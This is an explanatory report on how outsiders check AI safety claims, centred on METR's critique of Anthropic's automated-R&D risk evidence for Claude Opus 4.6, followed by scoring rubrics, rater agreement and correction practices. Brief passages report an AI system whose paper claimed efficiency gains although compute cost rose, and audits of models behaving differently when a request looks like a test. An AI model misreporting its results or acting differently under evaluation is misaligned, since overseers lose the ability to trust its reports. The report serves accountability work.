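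A reviewer's published disagreements are some of the best evidence that its approval is credible. METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, including criticism of the evidence on automated research in the February Risk Report.

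## A full check of one claim: Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research

METR published its objections to the February Risk Report one by one and marked the points that drew on private material. Readers can therefore follow a complete check of one claim and see how much of it an outsider could have done using only the public documents.

### The claim and its scope

The claim concerns AI that automates research and development (R&D). In the Risk Report, Anthropic describes three dangers. Very fast progress in one technology could upset the balance of power within or between countries. Models with dangerous goals could do enormous harm if they ran much of the research in an important field. If AI automated AI research, progress could speed up enough to create many other risks. Anthropic's best guess is that automated R&D is the threat most likely to transform the world.

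It concludes that the risk of such a catastrophe is very low. The conclusion covers Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, and the company's less capable models, but not Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic applies it both to the risk its own models add and to the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices.

Anthropic attaches no number to "very low" and says it has no consensus on a specific likelihood for this threat. Elsewhere in the same section, it calls the risk "low", which it uses as a separate rating. In the same document, it rates the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty, and the risk from existing ones as very low but not negligible. A reader should check "very low", the stronger claim, because Anthropic uses it in the summary and in the overall assessment.

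The finding also affected Anthropic's obligations. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, its policy required a written case for any model that crossed the threshold for automated AI research, showing how the company had identified and reduced the main risks from misaligned goals. Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February. Under the new one, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in a public roadmap when a model reaches the threshold, but it does not treat those goals as hard commitments.

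### The argument

Anthropic's argument has three premises:

1. Opus 4.6 can't fully automate AI research and isn't very close to doing so.
2. AI research is an "early proxy" for other fields, so a model that can't automate AI research can't automate them either.
3. If a model can't fully automate research, the risk of catastrophe is very low.

Anthropic offers evidence only for the first. It compares the model with an entry-level researcher (an L4 at Anthropic). This is a cautious test of full automation, because a model that can't replace the most junior researchers can't replace the whole staff.

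Four of the five pieces of evidence give the premise little support. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 hard programming problems, or 47%, but Anthropic gives no pass mark. The model scored at or near the maximum on most of an internal set of AI research tasks. On a second internal set, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. The model scored 0.613, which leaves equivalence possible but doesn't prove it. Anthropic also estimated that its models had been improving at a fairly steady pace, but said it had low confidence in this.

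The fifth piece of evidence is a staff survey, and the conclusion would not follow without it. Anthropic conceded in the Opus 4.6 system card that the model had saturated most of its automated tests, and that those tests therefore no longer helped rule out dangerous autonomy (quoted in lifearchitect, 2026, *The Memo*).

Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether it was more than 50% likely that better tools and scaffolding could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none of them thought so. They said the main gaps were that the model couldn't manage ambiguous week-long tasks and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities. They estimated that it raised productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

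### Nine issues

METR published an original and an updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* on 8 May 2026. METR recommends the original, which covers the Risk Report as Anthropic first published it. The updated version omits two issues that METR expected Anthropic to fix.

The original lists nine issues. METR calls an issue significant if it creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without overturning the main conclusion. The last column of the table shows what a reader would have needed in order to find each issue.

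| Issue | METR's rating | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| No argument that AI research is an early proxy for other fields | Significant | Risk Report |
| Large acceleration without full automation left out | Significant | Risk Report |
| Staff may misjudge how AI affects their work | Significant | Risk Report, read with METR's earlier trials |
| Only 16 responses | Minor | Risk Report |
| Follow-up with staff whose answers implied more risk | Minor | System card |
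| No answer available below "under 50%" | Significant | Private survey form, though the Risk Report mentions the 50% mark |
| A missing answer counted as a "no" | Significant | Private correspondence |
| Leading title and wording | Minor | Private survey form |
| The word "modest" dropped from the description of the improvements | Minor | Private survey form |

### What the Risk Report alone reveals

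The most damaging problem with the survey is the 50% mark. If 16 staff all thought there was a 1% chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, Anthropic could truthfully write that nobody thought the model met the threshold. It could write the same if they all thought the chance was 45%. Only the 1% estimates would support a claim of very low risk, but the published result doesn't distinguish between the two cases, and asking 1,600 people the same question wouldn't change that.

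A model able to replace junior researchers may still be a long way from causing a catastrophe, but Anthropic didn't make that argument. It based the "very low" rating on the model's limited capabilities, so it needed evidence that those limits were very likely to hold. METR suggests adding an answer such as "very unlikely (under 1%)" or letting staff enter any percentage.

METR treats the small sample as a minor issue, which seems right. If 15 randomly chosen staff all answered "no", as many as 18% of all staff could still think the model met the threshold, by the formula for a test with no failures. Anthropic didn't choose the 16 at random, though it included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles to make the group more representative.

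It matters more whether staff can answer the question at all. METR's randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity left it sceptical of people's reports of AI's effect on their own work. In one of METR's own surveys, summarised on its *Featured Research* page, 349 technical workers reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, but METR warns that there are reasons to doubt the size of the effect.

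If people tend to overrate AI, a staff survey could make a model look more dangerous than it is, so this weakness doesn't clearly favour Anthropic's conclusion. But for the key question, staff had to predict how capable the model could become with better tools, rather than report how much it was already helping them. METR especially doubts that people can make such predictions about a model they have hardly used. The answers also drew partly on experience with earlier versions of Opus 4.6.

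The second premise, that automation of AI research is an early proxy for automation in other fields, would fail if a model could, for example, automate research on cyberattacks first. METR thinks the premise is probably correct but wants an explicit argument for it. To make that argument, Anthropic could compare models with human experts in several fields, run controlled trials, or ask specialists who have tried to automate their own work. Simple benchmark results might be enough for fields where models are still very weak. METR didn't investigate the premise deeply because it lacked expertise in areas such as weapons and cybersecurity.

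**Acceleration.** The third premise has a more obvious problem. All three of the dangers Anthropic describes come from very fast progress or from AI doing most of the research, and neither requires AI to do everything. METR gives the example of models that do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the direction. If choosing the direction took a fifth of a project's time and models did the rest almost instantly, the project would go about five times faster without being fully automated.

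The weaknesses that staff found in Opus 4.6 don't rule this out, because setting priorities and handling ambiguity are largely what people would still be doing in METR's example. A model could fail as a drop-in replacement for a junior researcher and still greatly speed up the work of senior ones.

A reader can find this gap without METR's help. The same section ends by quoting Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, which cover models that "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. Anthropic concluded that its models did not meet this standard, but its preceding argument addressed only full automation.

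The history of the policy probably explains the mismatch. In March 2025, according to its policy log (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels, a lower one for fully automating entry-level work and a higher one for dramatic acceleration. The survey was designed to test the lower level. Anthropic then reused it in the Risk Report, under a new policy, as evidence for a broader claim.

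### What the system card adds

Five of the 16 staff (31%) first gave answers other than "unlikely within 3 months". As METR points out, Anthropic disclosed this in the system card, but someone who read only the Risk Report would have thought that all 16 agreed from the start. Anthropic went back to the five and reported that they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

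Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. Asking people what they meant by a surprising answer is reasonable, but asking just this group was likely to move the result only towards lower risk. If any of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction, the follow-up would not have caught it. METR adds that staff may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation than on a form.

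The card also gives a mean productivity gain of 152%, which is not in the Risk Report. A mean so far above the median of 100% suggests that a few people reported much larger gains than the rest. Their experience might be a better guide than the median to what the model can do for skilled users, although they might also have been the most enthusiastic.

### What only private material showed

Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and some details of the follow-up conversations. METR learned that one of the five people never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the response as a "no".

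The Risk Report's statement that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold was therefore inaccurate. METR suggested saying instead that one participant did not directly answer, and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up. One answer out of 16 makes little difference to the strength of the evidence, but it means the result was incomplete rather than unanimous, and no reader could have detected the mistake from the published documents.

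The form's wording favoured a reassuring answer. Its title mentioned ASL-4, and Anthropic was deciding whether the model required this stricter level of protection. Staff read in its first line that the survey was one of the main inputs to that decision. The key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", and it allowed only for "modest" improvements to the scaffolding. Anthropic left the word "modest" out of the Risk Report, which made the result sound slightly stronger, because staff had not said what larger improvements might achieve.

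Some of the private material favoured Anthropic. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it received only summaries of those conversations. It found the published summaries of the survey and of the monitoring generally consistent with what Anthropic had shared. Anthropic also sent an analysis of how staff used the model and examples of its mistakes, which METR considered meaningful further evidence that the risk was lower.

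METR needed private access to find the false statement, but it didn't need that access to see that the argument failed. Three of the five significant issues were visible in the Risk Report, and a careful reader could have worked out most of a fourth from the 50% mark.

### A conclusion the evidence did not establish

METR agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this. Based on the evidence in the Risk Report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion. In Zhao's terms, that evidence left the claim undecidable rather than showing that the risk was high.

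METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research and that the risk was very low. The argument breaks at the step between these two claims, where METR marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's view that the lack of full automation was enough to consider the risk low.

The evidence that persuaded METR came mostly from outside the Risk Report:

- METR had tested Opus 4.6 and many earlier Claude models on software tasks to estimate how long a task each could complete.
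- It had seen early results for the model on MirrorCode, another test.
- The public had been using the model for months, and there were no credible reports that it had substantially automated any scientific field relevant to the risk.

The last point is good evidence against full automation, which would be hard to miss once thousands of organisations had the model. It is weaker evidence against a large speed-up inside a few companies, which might have commercial reasons to keep it quiet. METR also gives no scores in the review and doesn't explain what result would have changed its mind, so a reader who wants to check its conclusion has to look up its evaluations and decide what result would count against it. BestHub's *Anthropic Warns*, a secondhand summary of Anthropic's later data, describes Opus 4.6 as handling twelve-hour tasks. That is well short of the week-long, ambiguous work that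 staff said it couldn't manage, so the summary is at least consistent with their assessment.

Much of this evidence didn't exist when Anthropic made the claim. Months of uneventful public use can show that the conclusion was right without showing that Anthropic had good enough grounds for it in February. METR's severity ratings also depend on this later evidence. Without it, METR would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have rated some of the issues as critical if the answers had been unsatisfactory.

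The review was also less useful because it came out more than two months after the Risk Report, when Anthropic had already announced Claude Mythos Preview. Readers in May had an outside opinion on the February claim, but it did not apply to the company's most capable model.

### Anthropic's side

On 10 February, Anthropic acknowledged that confidently ruling out the threshold for automated AI research was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore decided not to rely on those assessments alone, and published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. That was a sensible precaution, but a report on sabotage can't show how much a model would accelerate research if people used it as intended.

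In the Risk Report, Anthropic published the test score that had passed its own rule-out mark and admitted that the gap between Opus 4.6 and its researchers was getting harder to demonstrate with concrete tests. It limited its conclusion to "the time being" and promised more comprehensive reports if it became less confident. In the system card, it published the five awkward answers and warned that such assessments would become substantially more ambiguous. It also gave METR the material that exposed its mistake and asked for no redactions in METR's review.

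These disclosures are strong evidence against the idea that Anthropic was hiding the problem, but they make the "very low" rating harder to understand. If the best automated tests no longer help and the remaining judgement is more subjective than the company would like, the natural response is to state the conclusion less confidently, for instance as "low, with substantial uncertainty", the wording Anthropic used for novel weapons in the same document.

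### The expected correction

METR expected Anthropic to revise the Risk Report by explaining that one respondent had never directly answered and by restoring the word "modest". The update of 26 May 2026 doesn't confirm that Anthropic did so. According to Anthropic's policy log, that update changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, refined how the company updates its risk assessments between reports, and made minor changes to terminology. The entry doesn't mention the survey, but the log mainly tracks changes to the policy, so Anthropic could have corrected the Risk Report without recording it there.

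METR had promised a further review if the revised text contained anything that materially affected its opinions. Its *Updates* page lists no such review up to late November. One would expect this whether Anthropic had made exactly the anticipated changes or none.

The full correction would have left seven of the nine issues in place. The survey result would have been accurate, but it still would not have supported the conclusion. Both versions of METR's review show this, because METR calls the evidence inadequate in each.

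### Later evidence on the same question

Anthropic's later evidence deals more directly with acceleration, the possibility it had left out in February. In April, it clarified that its threshold of AI doubling the rate of progress refers to how fast AI capabilities improve overall, not to researchers' productivity. In the February survey, on which Anthropic's case depended, the median estimate was exactly a doubling of productivity. If the threshold had referred to productivity, that survey would have put Opus 4.6 at the threshold.

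BestHub reports that Anthropic surveyed 130 staff in May, and that they thought Claude had made them roughly four times as productive. The sample is about eight times as large as the first, as METR had recommended, but the productivity figure is still self-reported. More objective measures also have problems. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, and AI wrote 80% of the company's code.

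Neither figure directly measures the speed of research. If coding takes half the time in a project, doing it eight times faster makes the whole project only about 1.8 times faster. Some of the extra code may also have little value. Anthropic needs to say how much of its research was waiting for code before lines of code can be used to estimate the pace of progress.

In the August Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that research had become significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to the summary in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic also said that its clearest tests were saturated and no longer registered improvements. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was seeing signs that its models' ability to automate R&D was accelerating.

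This matches the threat better than the February argument, because a model can't pass as safe just by lacking some skill that a junior researcher has. It also gives outsiders a number to dispute. But it moves the claim much closer to its limit. In February, Anthropic argued that the model was far from full automation, whereas by August it acknowledged a speed-up and argued that it was less than a factor of two. A moderate error in that estimate could reverse the conclusion.

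System cards have relied partly on comparing one model with another, as when Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 5 with the stronger Mythos 5. This can work even when the tests are too easy to set a meaningful pass mark, as long as the two models score differently on them.

For Claude Opus 5.5, some outside evidence was available sooner. METR evaluated the model before its release and published a summary on 22 September, whereas its review of the Opus 4.6 claim had relied partly on months of public use. As with the Opus 4.6 claim, outside review of the August Risk Report took months. METR's review of the section on automated research appeared on 5 November, almost three months after the report. thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an outside review of the report, had not done so.

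In May, METR disputed Anthropic's argument but accepted that Opus 4.6 was not close to full automation. By November, it thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic had said in August that it had not reached a twofold speed-up. The range of METR's October estimate for the company includes a twofold speed-up, though that estimate concerns a newer internal model.

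## Who checks, how far checkers agree, and how claims are corrected

METR could find the false survey statement in Anthropic's February Risk Report because Anthropic gave METR private material. Most people who check safety claims have much less information.

Academics usually start from public documents. The six researchers at Simula tested no models, so they couldn't show that a reported figure was wrong. Academics who can send prompts to a model can also test its behaviour. The audit in *The Evaluation Differential* begins with behavioural evidence, such as whether a model acts differently when a request looks like a test, so that people without inside access can take part. Checking the model's internal states for signs of this usually requires the developer's help.

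Government institutes often test models before release, but the public may learn the results only from the developer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has sections on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI. A developer can get outside findings wrong. One day after publishing the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of the group's report.

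Journalists can question the company and reach many more people, but they must choose which finding to lead with. The Next Web reports that most coverage of Anthropic's August Risk Report led with the higher rating for misalignment risk. The Next Web's own article led with a failure in Anthropic's protections against biological weapons, which it considered more serious.

Independent readers such as thezvi have only the public documents, but they can publish within days and don't need a developer's approval.

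### A scoring rubric

These readers look for different things, so their verdicts are hard to compare. A scoring rubric gives them the same questions. Samadi proposed one in June 2026 for judging how well a public document supports a safety claim. The reviewer first identifies the claim, its scope, the threat and the threshold, and looks at the evidence, safeguards and arrangements for review. The reviewer then rates the document in eight categories:

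- 0: the information is absent, contradicted or purely rhetorical
- 1: the developer asserts something but doesn't connect it to evidence or a decision
- 2: the information is partly specified, with important gaps
- 3: the information is substantial, relevant to the decision and open about its limits
- 4: the information is explicit, backed by evidence, and open to challenge and updating

Each category has a weight, and the weights add up to 100. The total score is:

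total = sum of (weight × rating ÷ 4)

Samadi's example is a passage in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In it, OpenAI promises to publish information about its tests and its reasons for major deployments, and about safeguards if a model exceeds the High threshold.

| Category | Weight | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and scope | 10 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Threat and path to harm | 12 | 2 | 6 |
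| Capability evidence and elicitation | 14 | 2 | 7 |
| Threshold and decision rule | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Safeguards and residual risk | 18 | 2 | 9 |
| Governance and challenge | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Transparency, redaction and uncertainty | 10 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Monitoring, incidents and revision | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **61** |

The passage loses a point for scope because OpenAI partly decides which deployments are "major". It gets only 2 for safeguards because it doesn't explain how the public could judge whether they are adequate.

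The reviewer reports confidence in the evidence separately, as high, medium or low, because a well-organised document may rely on evidence that no outsider can see. Samadi chose medium here. Work that a developer doesn't report earns little or no credit. Redacted material can earn partial credit if the developer explains what it withheld and why, and readers can still assess the claim. The total excludes any category outside the document's stated scope. If monitoring were out of scope, for example, this passage would score 55 out of 88.

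The rubric is one author's proposal, and Samadi describes the weights as approximate. Adding up the points also lets strengths in some categories hide a fatal weakness in another. A document with full marks everywhere except a 0 for its threshold and decision rule would score 88, although readers couldn't tell which results would have changed its conclusion. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a protocol for publishing claims in which a claim must meet all six requirements. A reader of a system card could get some of the same benefit by using Samadi's eight ratings and ignoring the total.

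A document can also be rated highly when its conclusion doesn't follow from its evidence. Samadi considers the February Risk Report highly "audit-ready", while METR found the report's evidence on automated research inadequate. Both judgements can be right, and the report's clear structure probably made the gap in evidence easier to find.

### Whether two reviewers would agree

Samadi reports no test of whether two people using the rubric would reach the same score. A one-step difference in one category changes the total by 2.5 to 4.5 points. If a second reviewer were one step stricter in all eight categories, OpenAI's passage would score 36 instead of 61.

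Studies of similar scoring tasks give some idea of what to expect, but simple percentages of agreement can mislead. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), two people mark 100 items as pass or fail and agree on 90. Each passes 90 items, so they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved:

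kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) here, or about 0.44. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 scores. At that stage companies had earned roughly 30% of the available points, so chance would have produced about 58% agreement. That implies a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of around 0.75.

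*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) is closer to Samadi's task because its reviewers used a four-level scale. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and gives more weight to larger disagreements. Alpha was 0.75 for reports published with a model and 0.83 for later ones. Pairs of reviewers gave identical ratings 85.4% of the time and ratings within one level of each other 96.2% of the time. If Samadi's reviewers gave identical ratings 85.4% of the time in each category, independently of the other categories, they would agree on all eight ratings only about 28% of the time.

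Checkers seem to agree less on how good a disclosure is than on whether a developer made one. For *MetaGAI* (2026), two students specialising in language technology rated AI-generated documentation for 100 models and datasets on a five-point scale, and the correlation between their ratings was only 0.44. The studies use different measures, so the comparison is loose, but the difference is plausible. Samadi's ratings require judging both whether a developer disclosed something and how good the disclosure is.

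The level of agreement needed depends on how the score will be used. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) proposes an alpha of at least 0.70 for safety scoring, and at least 0.80 if the score decides whether a company may deploy a model or meets a legal requirement. By that standard, the reviewers of release-time reports agreed well enough for a safety score but not for a deployment decision. The paper also recommends that model cards include a figure for agreement between raters.

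A single figure can still make agreement look better or worse than it is. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two people rated seven ways of governing AI, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one step on two. Kappa was 0.53, 0.63 or 0.74, depending on how leniently the formula treated small disagreements. The researchers had chosen the most lenient version in advance and published all three, along with the raw agreement. Anyone who publishes a Samadi score could also show how far raters agree by having two people rate the document separately and publishing both sets of ratings.

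Companies can also get a score changed. The Transparency Index researchers sent each company its initial results, and the companies' responses raised scores by an average of 9.71 points, with AI21 Labs gaining 19. Companies can point out information that scorers missed, which makes the scores more accurate. But they have little reason to report a score that is too high, so errors in their favour are more likely to go uncorrected.

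### Limits on time and attention

Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) found 6 pages of assessment in the June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 and more than 200 in the April 2026 card for Mythos Preview. The August Risk Report added 186 pages, and thezvi judged almost all of them meaningfully new. Readers therefore can't save much time by skipping familiar material.

Inconsistent headings make model cards harder to search and compare. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found 947 different section names across the cards it examined, including 97 for information about how to use a model. It proposes a common set of 20 to 30 essential fields.

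Outsiders also start late, because a developer usually publishes a system card on the day it releases the model. A public check therefore can't influence the release decision. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic published the separate report on sabotage risk only after launch. Anthropic expects to publish a new risk report every three to six months, but METR's review of the February report took more than two months to appear. A review can therefore appear shortly before the next report, or after a more capable model has been released. More reviewers would help, but few people have both the technical knowledge and enough independence from developers.

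Developers may also learn to write for the rubric. Samadi warns that a company could mention all eight categories without producing stronger evidence. In the OpenAI example, raising the ratings for scope, governance and transparency from 3 to 4 would add 8 points without any new test of a model. Samadi therefore tells reviewers to check for connections, such as whether a threshold leads to a decision and whether a safeguard reduces a particular risk. This makes the rubric harder to game but relies more on reviewers' judgement, so they will probably find it harder to agree.

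### AI-written documents and AI checkers

System cards may get worse before they get better as AI takes over more of the writing. Staff won't rely on AI while it is obviously bad at the job, and they can safely rely on it once it is good. In between, its drafts are good enough to use but contain mistakes that hurried staff miss.

Faster AI development could make safety claims less reliable and harder to check. Developers may test earlier versions of a model because they lack time to test the final one, and may keep more evidence private to protect new research methods. Outsiders would have less time to find a mistake before the model, or its successor, caused harm. If the risks grew, companies would also have more reason to understate them.

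The opposite could also happen. AI could repeat more experiments and read more transcripts than staff could, and governments and rival companies would have stronger reasons to examine the results. It is too early to know which effect will be larger.

Outsiders could use AI too, but the evidence on how reliably it checks claims is mixed. Rasheed and colleagues point out that an AI system can write a research report in minutes, while a reader needs much longer to trace each claim to its source. They cite a study in which 40% to 80% of the citations in such reports were accurate, depending on the system.

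In another reported case, an AI system had to reduce the computing cost of training a model without losing accuracy. The cost rose, but the system's paper still claimed improved efficiency because accuracy had improved. A second AI reviewer may not help, because it often works from the same record as the writer. It may confirm that the paper is consistent without noticing that it answers the wrong question.

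Tiltack and colleagues cite an even worse result, in which an automated checker already in use accepted 291 of 302 answers (96%) labelled as unsupported. A simpler method that compared answers directly with the evidence accepted only 41 of them, but it also rejected more supported answers.

AI reviewers don't reliably agree with each other or with people. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three leading models of the time applied the same rubric to research plans, and agreement (kappa) was roughly 0.37 to 0.42. In *MetaGAI*, one model's ratings correlated only weakly with those of the two students (0.09 and 0.19). Newer models may do better, but anyone who relies on one needs to test it on claim checking first.

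Even simple facts need checking. Samadi started with a "Deep Research dossier", apparently produced by an AI research tool, that gave the wrong date for OpenAI's framework and relied on an outdated version of Google DeepMind's. Samadi found both mistakes by opening the original documents.

AI can still find real problems, especially with access to internal records. Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code to review the draft August Risk Report. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes. Its criticisms were that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported, that a system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident it could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

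A person can often confirm an AI checker's objection in a few minutes if the checker cites the passage and the conflicting evidence. If the checker finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the document is accurate, because the checker may have missed a problem. For now, AI is better suited to suggesting where to look than to approving a claim.

### From a finding to a correction

When someone finds a mistake, the developer needs to correct it in a way that reaches people who relied on the original claim. This requires dated versions and a change log that gives the old wording, the new wording and the reason for the change.

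The log for the Opus 4.6 card does this well for some scores. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered one result on BrowseComp, the web research test, from 83.97% to 83.73%. It explained that better detection of cheating had flagged three more solutions, which it had marked wrong without rerunning the test.

Small changes in wording can matter. In February, Anthropic changed the card's description of a promise to write sabotage risk reports, replacing "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 with "all future frontier models" to match the original promise. The added word narrows the commitment as the card describes it, and someone comparing two undated copies could easily have missed it.

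Tiltack and colleagues describe a related problem, in which someone edits a claim after a manager has approved it. The evidence and approval are genuine but apply to the earlier version, so the published claim looks better supported than it is. The researchers propose tying the evidence, approval and correction history to one exact version of the claim. They have tested this mainly with software models and don't show how common the problem is in practice.

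In academic publishing, Crossmark partly solves this problem by linking papers to later corrections and retractions. For AI documents, the nearest equivalent may be ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company policies and gives each entry an identifier, a date and a severity rating. Its entry *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) records 251 sentences modified in July 2026, many of them with changes to spacing, punctuation or page numbers. The low severity rating saves readers some work, but the service tracks documents and doesn't follow what happens to individual claims.

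A registry of claims would give each claim an identifier and record its exact wording, the versions of the document and model, its current status, any findings against it and the developer's reply. The status could be supported, contradicted, undecidable, corrected or withdrawn. The registry would also need rules for retiring old entries and settling disputes, like those Reuel and colleagues have for their database of test results.

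The August Risk Report contains a correction that belongs in such a registry. In May 2025, Anthropic deployed filters to stop its models from helping with biological weapons, but until April 2026 the filters didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The February report had not considered the platforms as a source of risk, so its readers could not have discovered the gap from it. Anthropic therefore changed its February rating from "very low" to "low", presumably for known chemical and biological weapons. Anyone who had cited the old rating would have learned of the change only from the new report or coverage of it.

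Anthropic revised its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 11 June 2026, two days after publishing it, after outside criticism. The original card described a hidden safeguard that limited the models' help with frontier AI development. On 10 June, Willison (2026) quoted the passage, which another writer, Jonathon Ready, had highlighted, in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called it the damaging part of the card's safety story. thezvi notes that the revision came within 48 hours of a strongly negative reaction.

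Anthropic changed the safeguard as well as the text. The original description seems to have been accurate, and critics objected to the safeguard it described. Public criticism can work quickly, as it did here, when the problem is easy to understand and affects paying customers. A missing premise in a biological assessment is unlikely to provoke the same reaction. Readers who have only the revised card can find the original wording in Willison's quotation.

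Anthropic published Mythos 5's three objections alongside the August Risk Report without resolving them first. It said that addressing the first two in more detail would have been worthwhile if it had had more time. The redacted incident remained redacted. The critic was Anthropic's own model rather than an outsider, but the case shows that a company can acknowledge a criticism, call it fair and still leave the document unchanged.

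A single member of the US Congress can also question a company and embarrass it, but can't compel it to answer. The Office of Rep. Casar wrote to Anthropic about security incidents during its model evaluations, then sent a second letter objecting that nothing in the company's reply suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

A stronger system would name a body that has to reply to serious findings by a deadline, either correcting the claim or explaining why it stands. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of a risk report, but that wouldn't oblige anyone to respond to findings already published.

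Critics also need to avoid discouraging openness. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its missing filters. If only the company that discloses a failure is criticised, its competitors learn to disclose less. Critics can reduce this problem by asking other developers whether they have checked for the same failure.
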